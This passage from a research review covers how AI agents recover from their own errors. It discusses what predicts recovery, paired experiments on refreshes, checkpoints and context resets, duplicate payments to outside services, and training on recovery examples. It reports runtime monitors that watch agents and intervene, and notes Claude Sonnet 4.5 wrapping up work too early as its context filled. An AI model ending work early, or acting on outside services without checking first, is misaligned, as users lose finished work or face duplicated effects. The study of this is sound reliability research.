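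More time after an error could also hurt recovery if the error spreads before anyone can see it. Half of the failed coding runs Zhao and colleagues annotated had passed the point of no return by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show an outward sign of the error. Takeover tests can vary the time since an error, but the failures Hu and colleagues used also differed between depths.

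The best-known figures on repeated attempts come from *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness for coding agents and reports on GPT-4 Turbo's file edits across 2,294 programming tasks. A syntax checker rejected badly formed edits and showed the agent what was wrong. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually producing an accepted edit, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. These figures imply that about 78% of first attempts were accepted.

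The agent got an edit accepted in 810 of the 1,365 sequences that began with a rejection. The successful sequences contained 2.2 failed attempts on average, compared with 5.59 in the unsuccessful ones. But a sequence counts as unsuccessful if the agent does anything other than edit after a rejection, even if it stops to reread the file, which is often sensible.

The figures are also old, and models have since become better at editing. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found fewer editing failures among stronger models. It also describes a run in which an agent tried the same kind of replacement on one file 183 times without success until it reached its cost limit.

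The more recent *SkillHorizon* results also show the odds of recovery falling after several failed attempts. Both sets of results are correlational, and the difficulty of the repair could explain both the repeated failures and the lower odds. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, so a retry is not in itself a bad sign.

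### Does one departure lead to another?

Lee mainly asked why a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

For each task, Lee defined a usual path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the model's own family. If *T* is the set of tools in a run and *C* is the usual set, the run's adherence is

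|*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|

For example, if the usual tools are a file reader, a search engine and email, a run that uses the file reader, the search engine and a calendar scores 2/4, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task.

Lee then looked at 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. After a call outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, rising from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. Comparing calls within the same run holds the task and model fixed.

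Lee concludes that departures reinforce themselves and cause failure. A more ordinary explanation for the first claim is that agents use tools in bursts. An agent that opens a calendar to find a meeting may call the calendar again to read the details. Both calls are outside the usual set, but the first didn't push the agent off course. Comparing runs of the same task doesn't rule this out, because the agent may be doing different things at the same point in each run.

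A departure from the usual path is also not necessarily an error. The rise was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 points in successful ones, so it does little to distinguish failure from success. If about 41% of calls after a departure are also departures, about 59% are back on the usual path. The self-conditioning experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes, because the researchers inserted the initial mistakes themselves.

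The timing of the adherence gap is also hard to interpret. Lee found no clear difference in adherence between successful and failed runs in the first half, a small one at the three-quarter mark and a larger one at the end, and interprets this as evidence of gradual drift. But if a run stops before its last step, such as sending an email, it never uses the email tool, and its low final adherence would be a result of the failure.

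### Do agents learn from earlier recoveries?

Duan and colleagues looked for learning within a run. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every error that began afterwards in the same run, which gave 613 pairs.

| | Pairs | Later error recovered | Later recovery took no more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of error | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

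(The last column covers only pairs in which the agent recovered from both errors and the steps were clear.)

An agent may be able to reuse what it learned from its first recovery. For example, an agent that has typed into the wrong field once and fixed it may well know what to do the second time, since the earlier fix is still in its context.

But the same result would appear without any learning if some types of error are easier to recover from than others. The agent recovered from the first error in every pair, so that error is probably of an easy type, and a second error of the same type is probably easy too. Suppose there are ten equally common types of error, five with an 85% chance of recovery and five with a 15% chance, and that nothing earlier in the run affects these chances. Agents would then recover from 74.5% of later errors of the same type and 47.3% of those of a different type,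 almost exactly what Duan and colleagues observed.

Differences in speed have the same problem. If a type of error always takes two steps to fix, every later recovery from it takes "no more steps" than the earlier one. The pairs are also not independent, because a run with two errors contributes at most one pair, while a run with five can contribute ten.

Another reason for doubt is that each of the 200 same-type pairs is in one sense a failure to learn, since an agent that had fully learned from its first mistake would not repeat that type of mistake. The agent may still have become better at fixing it. Comparing first and later errors of each type would be a better test, and removing the earlier recovery from the agent's history would be better still.

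### The choice of model

Models differ in how often they recover. On the ReInBench tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a much larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The comparison controls for the tasks but not the errors, since each model made its own.

Kraishan injected the same faults into the same tasks for three reasoning models and for versions from the same families that don't write out long reasoning. The reasoning models treated the fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher, so there may be no difference. The study compared only three pairs of models, one of which had trouble with the tool format, so it doesn't establish much about reasoning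 models in general.

Increasing model size may improve recovery less than ordinary success. Among six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success when the tools worked but only 4.9 points more recovery. The models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides size.

### Context length and unused evidence

The evidence that a long context predicts failure within a task is poor, though it is a plausible danger sign. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor that used only the number of turns and the amount of text so far. Between the first and tenth turns, it scored about 0.50 within tasks. Across tasks, it did better than one that used the model's internal activations, presumably because some tasks involve more text than others.

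This result applies to the early part of coding runs. In Vending-Bench, where runs are far longer, the date when the context window filled up also poorly predicted when sales stopped. Neither result concerns recovery from a known error. The experiments with planted mistakes suggest that what the context contains may matter more than its length.

The context may contain evidence that the agent is wrong. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents rarely acted on such evidence. In 32 of the 68 runs that contained it, the evidence was already in the context when the agent made the error. Without successful runs for comparison, we can't tell from these figures how much using the evidence improves an agent's chances.

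### Predicting recovery when the error occurs

Duan and colleagues combined several signs in ReCoF, a method that predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. It works as follows:

1. ReCoF takes the task's goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. These include the agent's reasoning, its actions and any screenshots.
2. Classifiers trained on earlier errors estimate the chance of recovery from the text, the images, and the two together.
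3. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same material and gives its own verdict.
4. A logistic regression combines the estimates, taking into account the verdict and which model is running the agent.

The researchers trained ReCoF on 559 desktop errors, tuned it on 228 and tested it on 238, with no task in more than one group. For comparison, they directly asked GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction and adapted four methods designed to detect failures or misbehaviour.

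The table gives *Macro-F1* scores. For each outcome, F1 combines precision (the share of a method's predictions of that outcome that are right) and recall (the share of actual cases that the method finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for recovery and non-recovery.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoF | 73.5% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Asking the language model | 68.8% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
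| Wink | 66.3% | 66.1% | 41.6% |
| AgentForesight | 61.5% | 68.9% | 47.8% |
| Sentry | 61.1% | 72.9% | 50.8% |
| PrefixGuard | 58.6% | 47.5% | 55.4% |

ReCoF did best for every model, but some of the margins are tiny. The published percentages imply that the test included 63 errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5. ReCoF classified 76.5% of them correctly on average, compared with 76.2% for simply asking the language model, a difference of less than one error. The gain for Kimi K2.5 is larger but is based on 55 errors, and the agent failed to recover from 18 of them.

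If an operator intervened whenever ReCoF predicted non-recovery, roughly three in ten interventions would interrupt an agent that was going to recover. ReCoF would also miss 25% to 41% of the errors that required intervention, depending on the model. And it would need another program to detect the errors, because the researchers had already marked them in the test.

It is also unclear how much ReCoF learns from the run and how much from the task. Keeping the test tasks separate stops it from memorising them, but it can still recognise a hard task from its description. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that this can matter when they tested the failure predictor EarlyEval, also on new tasks. Before the agent had acted, EarlyEval scored up to 0.72 across tasks but exactly 0.50 within them. After one step, its within-task scores were still only 0.49 to 0.52.

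Their own predictors did no better early on. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. For three older Llama models, scores on the same runs rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In a third collection, failures by stronger models were generally harder to predict, with scores of 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

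These results don't refute ReCoF, because the two studies predict different things. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted how a whole run would end, often before anything had gone wrong. ReCoF starts from a known error, so it has more information. But each model in ReInBench attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether ReCoF would distinguish a run that recovers from one that doesn't on the same task. Until someone tests that, ReCoF's scores are correlational evidence.

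The table rates the evidence for each predictor.

| Predictor | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the error | Agents recover far more often when a tool reports its own failure | Experimental and strong for tool faults, less certain for an agent's own false beliefs |
| Task difficulty | Strongly predicts task failure, and recovery is rarer in complex tasks | Correlational for failure, experimental for complexity |
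| Time since onset | Most recoveries come early | Correlational |
| Earlier failed attempts | The odds of a fix fall after repeated failures | Correlational, and hard repairs could explain it |
| Departure from the usual path | The next call is 22.7 points more likely to depart too | Within-task, but weak evidence of cause and not a direct measure of recovery |
| Earlier recoveries | Later errors of the same type recover more often | Correlational, and easy error types could explain it |
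| Model | Recovery rates differ, with no clear advantage for reasoning models | Same tasks and sometimes same faults, but few models |
| Context length | No useful early signal of failure in coding runs | Within-task for failure, little direct evidence on recovery |
| Use of contradicting evidence | Agents in failed runs rarely act on it | Correlational and weak, from failed runs only |

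## Do resets and checkpoints beat letting the agent continue?

Help may not save an agent that would fail on its own, so even a perfect prediction of failure isn't enough to decide whether to step in. An operator needs to compare what would happen with and without help from the same point in the run. In the few studies that make this comparison, help saved some runs and ruined others that were going well. Whether it saves more runs than it ruins depends on what it changes and when it comes.

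### Five kinds of help

In a derailed run, the agent's context, the environment, or both may be wrong. The usual kinds of help differ in which of these they change.

| Kind of help | Effect on the context | Effect on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing an observation | Adds an up-to-date view of the environment | None |
| Prompting a new plan | Adds an instruction to reconsider | None |
| Clearing or summarising the context | Removes old text or replaces it with a summary | None |
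| Restoring a checkpoint | Brings back an earlier version | Brings back an earlier version of whatever the system saved |
| Restarting from written notes | Removes everything except the notes | None, or a return to the starting state |

The agent that renamed an account "Alex Turner" had errors in both its context and its environment. Clearing its context might have removed the belief that Alex had received its question, but the account would have kept the wrong name. Restoring a checkpoint from before the renaming could have fixed both errors if the checkpoint included the company's user directory. Neither method would have taken back the message to the wrong colleague.

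### Two branches of the same run

An ordinary run has only one outcome, so nobody can tell from it whether help made a difference. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, get around this with *paired evaluation*:

1. Run the agent to a chosen point and save the environment and the full history.
2. Make two identical copies. Let the agent continue unaided in one, and apply the help in the other.
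3. Let both copies finish and record whether each completes the task.
4. Repeat this for many tasks.

A pair is a rescue if only the helped copy succeeds, and a harm if only the unaided copy does. In the other pairs, the help made no difference to the outcome. The average effect of the help is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so methods with very different rescue and harm rates can have the same average effect. The table shows invented results for two methods, each tested on 100 pairs.

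| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies succeed | 59 | 40 |
| Rescues | 5 | 24 |
| Harms | 1 | 20 |
| Both copies fail | 35 | 16 |
| Success without help | 60% | 60% |
| Success with help | 64% | 64% |

Both methods raise success by four points. Method A rarely changes anything, so an operator could leave it on all the time. Method B causes a third of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, which makes it too risky to use on every run. But if an operator could predict which runs Method B would rescue and use it only on those, success would rise to 84%, compared with 65% for Method A.

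Chance can inflate both counts. If each copy succeeds half the time regardless of the help, useless help will produce about 25 rescues and 25 harms in 100 pairs. Xiao and colleagues largely avoided this by having the model always choose its most likely next word and by replaying the environment exactly. But always choosing the most likely word doesn't always make runs repeatable. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran engineering tasks three times under identical conditions, and the three runs ended differently in about a quarter of cases. Continuing a third copy without help would show how many apparent rescues and harms come from chance.

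### What happens after a refresh

Xiao and colleagues tested refreshes on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. The agent was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, which could take up to 64 actions. A quarter of the way through each task, the harness showed the agent either the correct observation or the one from two actions earlier. The environment didn't change. In one branch the agent carried on, and in the other the harness refreshed the context by running an extra "look" command and adding the result.

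| Observation shown | Tasks | Rescues | Harms | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Two actions old | 106 | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Refreshing seems to help when the agent has been misled and to hurt when it hasn't, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. In a second set of 100 tasks, the changes were 0 and +4 points. Even after an outdated observation, refreshing hurt in ten tasks, which the average doesn't show.

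The researchers also varied the delay before the refresh, using 93 tasks that the agent had completed without interference. A refresh helped more after an old observation than after a correct one, by 14 points with no delay, 18 after one action, 15 after two and 14 after four. The largest and smallest of these differences are only four tasks apart, which is weak evidence that timing matters. The results also can't be extended to derailments that have lasted for dozens of steps.

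The effect of a refresh has to be measured against unaided recovery. At a delay of one action, the agent completed 74 of the 93 tasks (80%) when an old observation was followed by a refresh, and 63 without the refresh. The refresh rescued 15 runs and harmed four, and the other 59 successes would have happened without it.

The reason refreshing works is less clear. In another test on 67 tasks, the harness ran the "look" command but hid the result from the agent. When the harness did this four actions after an old observation, success still rose by 10.4 points, compared with 13.4 for a full refresh. The hidden refresh rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Perhaps any interruption can get the agent out of an unproductive pattern, much as a routine summary can accidentally break a loop.

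In the same situation, asking the agent to make a new plan raised success by only 1.5 points. When the agent had seen a correct observation, the same request lowered success by 14.9 points, more than either version of the refresh did. This resembles the experiments on single answers, in which models asked to review correct work often made it worse.

### Choosing which runs to refresh

ReCoF, the method that predicts recovery when an error occurs, estimates only how the agent will do by itself. Xiao and colleagues built the *Causal Intervention Router* to estimate the effect of help as well. From signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress, it predicts three things: whether the agent has received a faulty observation, its chance of success without a refresh (*p*₀), and its chance with one (*p*₁). It then calculates

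(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₁)

The first term is large when the agent is likely to fail alone and succeed with a refresh. The second is large when the agent is likely to succeed alone and fail with a refresh, and it counts double because the researchers wanted to avoid harm. With *p*₀ = 0.3 and *p*₁ = 0.6, the result is 0.18, which favours a refresh. With *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.6, it is −0.10, so the router leaves the agent alone even though a refresh would slightly raise its expected success. The router also requires a high probability of a faulty observation before it refreshes, and it refreshes at most once per run.

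Xiao and colleagues point out that these terms are not true probabilities of rescue and harm. The two invented methods in the earlier table have the same *p*₀ and *p*₁, so the formula would give them the same score, although one harms 1% of runs and the other 20%.

The router's test covered 75 new tasks, each under four conditions: a correct observation, one that was one action old, one that was two actions old, and a missing one. Across these 300 runs, the router raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%. It intervened in 49 runs, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, and made no difference to the outcome of the other 36. It never intervened when the observation was correct. Nine of the 11 new successes and both new failures occurred when the observation was two actions old, and the success rate in that condition rose from 60.0% to 69.3%.

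The overall gain depends on the mix of conditions, and three-quarters of these runs contained a planted fault. An agent that seldom receives an outdated observation would gain much less. A simpler policy, which refreshed whenever an observation looked suspicious, refreshed about as often as the router, rescued six runs and harmed none. The router beat it by one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for selective refreshing than for the router's particular formula.

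A second paired study covered several kinds of failure. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, used a monitor that diagnoses loops, stalls and unsupported reasoning, then gives the agent advice drawn from earlier successful repairs. At each of 200 points where the monitor flagged a need to intervene, they continued the run once with the advice and once without it. Agents recovered within about ten steps in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

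A language model judged recovery, and people agreed with its judgments 82% of the time. The comparison is encouraging for this kind of help, but more than half of the 60.5% could be recoveries that would have happened anyway. When the system didn't check whether an agent needed help, its average score on a shopping benchmark fell to 0.136, below the unassisted agent's 0.170.

One shopping run shows how this kind of harm can happen. Whenever the page stayed the same, a different monitor, AgentGuard, warned the agent that it was making no progress. Such a warning had ended a search loop in an earlier task. But in this run the agent had just selected the right product options, which didn't change the page. After the warning, it left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

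### Returning to a checkpoint

A refresh can correct what an agent believes about its files but can't repair the files. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind system saves the agent's context and working directory before every decision. The agent can use tools to list earlier checkpoints and return to one. When it goes back, it writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the restored context. The agent chooses when to go back, but this is simplest to count as assisted recovery because the harness suggests going back whenever a checker rejects the agent's work.

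The researchers compared AgentRewind with other strategies on 82 long engineering tasks. Each task had a hidden list of requirements, and after each submission the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended in failure after five consecutive rejections for the same requirement. The table shows average success over three runs.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
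| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead was modest on the shortest third of the tasks and much larger on the rest. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind also raised the success rate in two other harnesses, by 23.2 and 15.8 points.

In a task involving Astropy, a software library for astronomers, returning to an earlier point preserved more than continuing or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the library and catalogue a set of image files, including six that were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. In the run that continued, the agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Each restart brought back the originals but discarded the finished repairs,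 and 26 restarts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, but it then returned to the moment before cataloguing and used the right setting, which kept both the repairs and the original files.

These tasks suit checkpoints unusually well because their designers chose work in which ordinary operations destroy information, and checked that doing the steps in the wrong order caused failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general set of 89 command-line tasks, agents completed 74 with AgentRewind, 70 by continuing and 63 by restarting. Restarting had beaten continuing on the first benchmark, but did worse here, perhaps because agents on Terminal-Bench had more good work to lose.

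Zhuang and colleagues also made a paired comparison using 50 runs that had already failed by continuing. They gave the agents in both branches a fresh allowance of rejections and told them to try a different approach. Four runs succeeded by continuing, and 15 succeeded with the option to go back to a checkpoint. They didn't publish how many runs succeeded only by continuing, but it can't be more than four, so between 11 and 15 succeeded only with the option to go back. This is good evidence for offering a checkpoint to an agent that has failed repeatedly. It is little evidence about an agent that has just made its first mistake, because continuing had already failed in every run tested.

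### When restoring doesn't work

AgentRewind with parts removed performed worse than no rewind in two of three cases. Agents that continued without rewinding succeeded on 62.2% of tasks.

| Version of AgentRewind | Success with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but leaves the context alone | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but leaves the files alone | 43.9% |

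Restoring only the context to a checkpoint leaves the agent remembering files as they were then, even though they have since changed. Similarly, clearing the context after an agent has damaged its environment may erase its only record of the damage.

Without a note, the agent returns to the situation where it made its mistake, and nothing stops it from making the same mistake again. The model in this experiment always chose its most likely output, so it was especially prone to repeating mistakes. An agent that chooses more randomly might need the note less.

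Restoring also fails if the checkpoint already contains the error. If the agent that ordered nine trophies had returned to the step before the order, it would still have believed there were nine award categories. In the takeover tests by Hu and colleagues, errors often stayed hidden for more than ten steps, so going back ten steps from the point of discovery would often restore the mistaken belief along with the files.

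The agent also needs a way to know that it should return to a checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues relied on a checker that rejected unfinished work. Without such a checker, an agent with a false belief may see no reason to go back.

### Clearing the context and starting from notes

Clearing the context should help most when old text is misleading the agent but the environment is still sound. Letta's takeover test supports this, since the new agents did best when they received the old agent's files but not its history. When Li, Li and colleagues blanked out a model's earlier replies, the average gain was small, with many cases rescued and many others harmed.

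Anthropic's engineers found that during long coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as its context window filled, a behaviour they call "context anxiety". They reported that summarising the older history wasn't enough to prevent this, so their harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a structured handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The fresh agent depended on this handoff for anything the files didn't show.

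According to an account from the conference series AI Engineer, Anthropic's agents use a related design for large programming projects. They leave behind a list of features marked by whether each passes its tests, a progress file, a code repository and a script that starts the program. This handoff is safer than a summary alone because the next agent can check the test results. However, if the previous agent misunderstood the request, the next agent may pick up the misunderstanding from the feature list.

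Resets can also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of a harness that used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When engineers tried the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the resets were no longer needed, which shows that assumptions built into a harness can become outdated. Newer models have since replaced both. The resets were a planned part of long runs, so they are only indirect evidence about rescuing an agent that has derailed.

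Adding notes without clearing anything can hurt performance. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a notepad whose contents the harness inserted into the context at every step. On tasks that would take a person at least half an hour, the notepad didn't improve any model's average partial-credit score. They describe six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but both groups include models whose scores dropped by 0.03. Four models had clearly larger drops, the largest being Kimi K2.5's, from 0.85 to 0.71.

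Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing notes and rereading a growing notepad used up steps and context. Their agents had at most 70 steps and a limited number of input tokens per run, so this overhead could shorten a run. The agents could also still see their ordinary history, so the notes had little to add. This is a good reason not to add a notepad by default, but it doesn't show that notes are useless after a reset, when they may be all the agent has. The AgentRewind results suggest that notes can be very valuable then.

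Ji and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they kept all of their recovery advice in the agent's context. Agents averaged a shopping score of 0.364 when they received advice only after a matching failure, and 0.296 when they could also see all of the advice throughout the run.

### Effects outside the agent's reach

AgentRewind can restore files in the working directory, but it can't undo a payment, an email or any other change to an outside service. Rewinding past a payment could make things worse, because it removes the agent's record of paying, and the agent may pay again unless the note mentions the payment.

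*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated business systems. Its main comparison left out checkpoints because nobody can save and restore a remote payment or cloud service. In the main test, the service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. The agents ran on two small Llama models, which completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but simple retries still duplicated an effect in more than half of the trials.

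Whether retrying worked depended heavily on when the fault occurred. In tests with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, when a request failed before changing anything, retrying led to recovery in 78.4% of the trials that the model could otherwise complete, compared with 21.5% when the change had already gone through. On four tasks, a fault could also interrupt a change halfway. Retrying never worked in those cases, and checking the state first worked on only one of the four tasks. On another, a leftover lock file blocked the agent's version control software, and checking the state didn't remove it.

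Current models often handle a lost confirmation well if the harness leaves retries to them. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in simulated services with instructions to do everything exactly once. The six strongest duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the runs where a confirmation was lost, because they usually checked before trying again. When Li put an automatic retry mechanism between four of the models and the services, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

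Checking fails if the first request is still on its way. The agent sees no payment and sends a second request, and both go through. This happened in 56% of such runs even with the strongest models. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, having the harness wait two minutes before checking prevented almost every duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

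A better solution is to attach a unique key, called an *idempotency key*, to each request. Li found duplicates in only 6% of the runs with long, variable delays when keys were available for every action and the harness attached them automatically. The protection works only if retries use the same key as the original request. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

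### When waiting is better

Waiting gives agents that can recover alone time to do so, so that help goes mainly to agents that are stuck. The harm from waiting depends on how much damage a derailed agent does in the meantime. Suppose 100 runs derail. In 50 of them, the agent has a 50% chance of recovering alone at each step, and in the other 50 it will never recover without help. An operator's help works 60% of the time in either group. The table shows how many of the 100 runs recover if each derailed step also carries a risk of permanent failure.

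| | No risk per step | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 50 | 42 | 36 |
| Help at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait four steps, then help | 79 | 61 | 48 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why no single rule works in every case. If mistakes are easy to undo, waiting a few steps is much better than intervening at once, because the agent would often have recovered on its own in that time. With a 20% risk per step, waiting is worse. An agent that is sending payments or deleting the only copy of something should stop until someone knows what has already happened.

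Waiting is therefore the better choice soon after an ordinary failed command, when the agent can see the error and further attempts do no lasting harm. Most recoveries in ReInBench took only a few steps, and the refresh experiment suggests that interrupting an agent that is on course can do harm. Help is easier to justify after several failed attempts at the same problem. If the files are damaged and there is a checkpoint from before the error, the best-supported option is to restore both the files and the context and include a note about the failure.

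An operator can check such a rule by letting a random share of derailed runs continue without a reset, where that is safe. Without those runs, every recovery that follows a reset appears to be caused by it, even when the agent was about to fix the problem itself.

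## Can agents be trained to recover?

An operator who relies on resets has to step in every time an agent derails. Training could instead change how the agent responds to its own mistakes. Agents trained on examples of recovery do better on most measures, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better recovery.

### What flawless demonstrations leave out

The simplest way to train an agent is by imitation. Researchers collect successful runs by an expert, often a stronger model, and train the agent to predict the expert's next action. If the expert never types into the wrong field, the runs contain no examples of how to recover from that mistake. When the agent makes it, the agent faces a situation that its training didn't cover.

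Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step in the situations an expert would reach, and the task takes *T* steps. If no mistake led to another, the learner would make *Tε* mistakes on average. In the worst case, the average grows with the square of the task's length, up to *T*²*ε*.

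An agent that has a 0.1% chance of derailing at each step (*ε* = 0.001) and never recovers takes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. In a 200-step task, the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the agent instead has a 25% chance of recovering at each derailed step, it averages about 0.4 wrong steps in a 100-step task, and doubling the task's length roughly doubles that number.

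### Training on the learner's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far and tries again.

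With this method, the total loss from mistakes can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². The guarantee depends on the expert being able to recover within a few steps of the learner's mistake. It is of little use for irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because no expert can show the agent how to undo them.

Two studies adapted the idea to coding agents and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let an agent start each training task and had a stronger model take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the agent only on the stronger model's part of each run.

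The larger agent solved 31.2% of the problems before this training. It solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs, and 39.0% after training on 961 expert runs and 961 takeovers. With more expert runs added, it solved 40.0%, but only 31.8% when the training also covered its own steps before each takeover. It had presumably learned to imitate its mistakes along with the corrections. The smaller agent did equally well whether or not the training covered those steps.

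Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, they randomly chose whether the student or a teacher model acted, and the teacher labelled every turn. Their 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the problems, compared with 22.9% after training on complete teacher runs. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

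Both studies measured completed tasks, so the agents may simply have made fewer mistakes. The closest measure of recovery is how often agents got stuck in loops. Among the larger agent's runs that ended without a submitted solution, Lauffer and colleagues attributed 58.0% to loops before training, 50.0% after training on ordinary expert runs and 53.7% for the best version trained with takeovers. On this evidence, the takeovers helped the agent solve problems but did not make it better at leaving loops.

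### Turning failures into examples

Hu and colleagues built a training set specifically for recovery, using different tasks from those in their CUA-Recovery test. They made each example as follows:

1. They replayed a failed run to a point at or after its root cause.
2. The model to be trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued from there with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, the hint also gave the observation that contradicted the mistake. After eight more failures, it named the affected data too. If none of these attempts worked, a teacher model got one try with the fullest hint.
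3. They kept the first continuation that a checking program accepted as completing the task.
4. They removed the hint and discarded any continuation that revealed information from it. The model then learned to produce the continuation from the task and the faulty history alone.

For the agent that ordered nine trophies, the first hint might point to the miscount, the second to the ten categories in the document, and the third to the order. The method produced 8,577 examples, averaging 60 steps each. The set excludes failures that nobody could repair, so it probably contains too few of the hardest errors.

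As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on an equal volume of successful runs from the same tasks. The takeover columns below show averages over the six depths, using the untrained model's own failures. The completion columns count a task as completed if any of three tries succeeded.

| Training examples | Noticed the error | Requirements met after takeover | Completed after takeover | Completed from a clean start | Completed from a clean start, unseen web tasks |
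|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The untrained model had already failed every one of these takeover tasks, so any retrained model might do better just by behaving differently. The control matters because it shares that advantage. Training on successful runs produced about half of the gain in requirements met but only a quarter of the gain in noticing errors, so the recovery examples also helped.

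Training helped little with errors that had lasted a long time. When the trained model took control 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, it detected about twice as many errors as the untrained model, but neither model completed any tasks. At 25 steps, the trained model met 14.3% of the requirements, compared with 3.9% for the untrained model.

The pattern was similar on another agent's failures. When the trained model took over from EvoCUA-32B immediately after the root cause, it completed 12.7% of tasks, compared with 6.4% for EvoCUA-32B. At 20 steps after the root cause, it noticed more errors than EvoCUA-32B (44.6% versus 32.7%) but completed fewer tasks (3.1% versus 4.6%).

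### Rewarding recovery

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries tasks and training makes the actions that earned rewards more likely. A single reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which step went wrong. Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, searches for that step by comparing runs of the same task that began identically and then diverged, and by looking for points where a run returned to an earlier sequence of actions and results.

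A guide model turns what it finds into a hint. The software restores the environment to its state after the suspect steps, and the agent continues with the hint in its context. If the original run earned reward *r*₀ and the continuation earns *r*₁, every new action gets the credit

(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*σ*, limited to the range from −1 to 1

where *σ* measures how much credit varies among the original runs in the batch. A continuation that does no better than the original therefore earns no credit. As in CUA-Recovery, the hint is absent when the model learns from the result.

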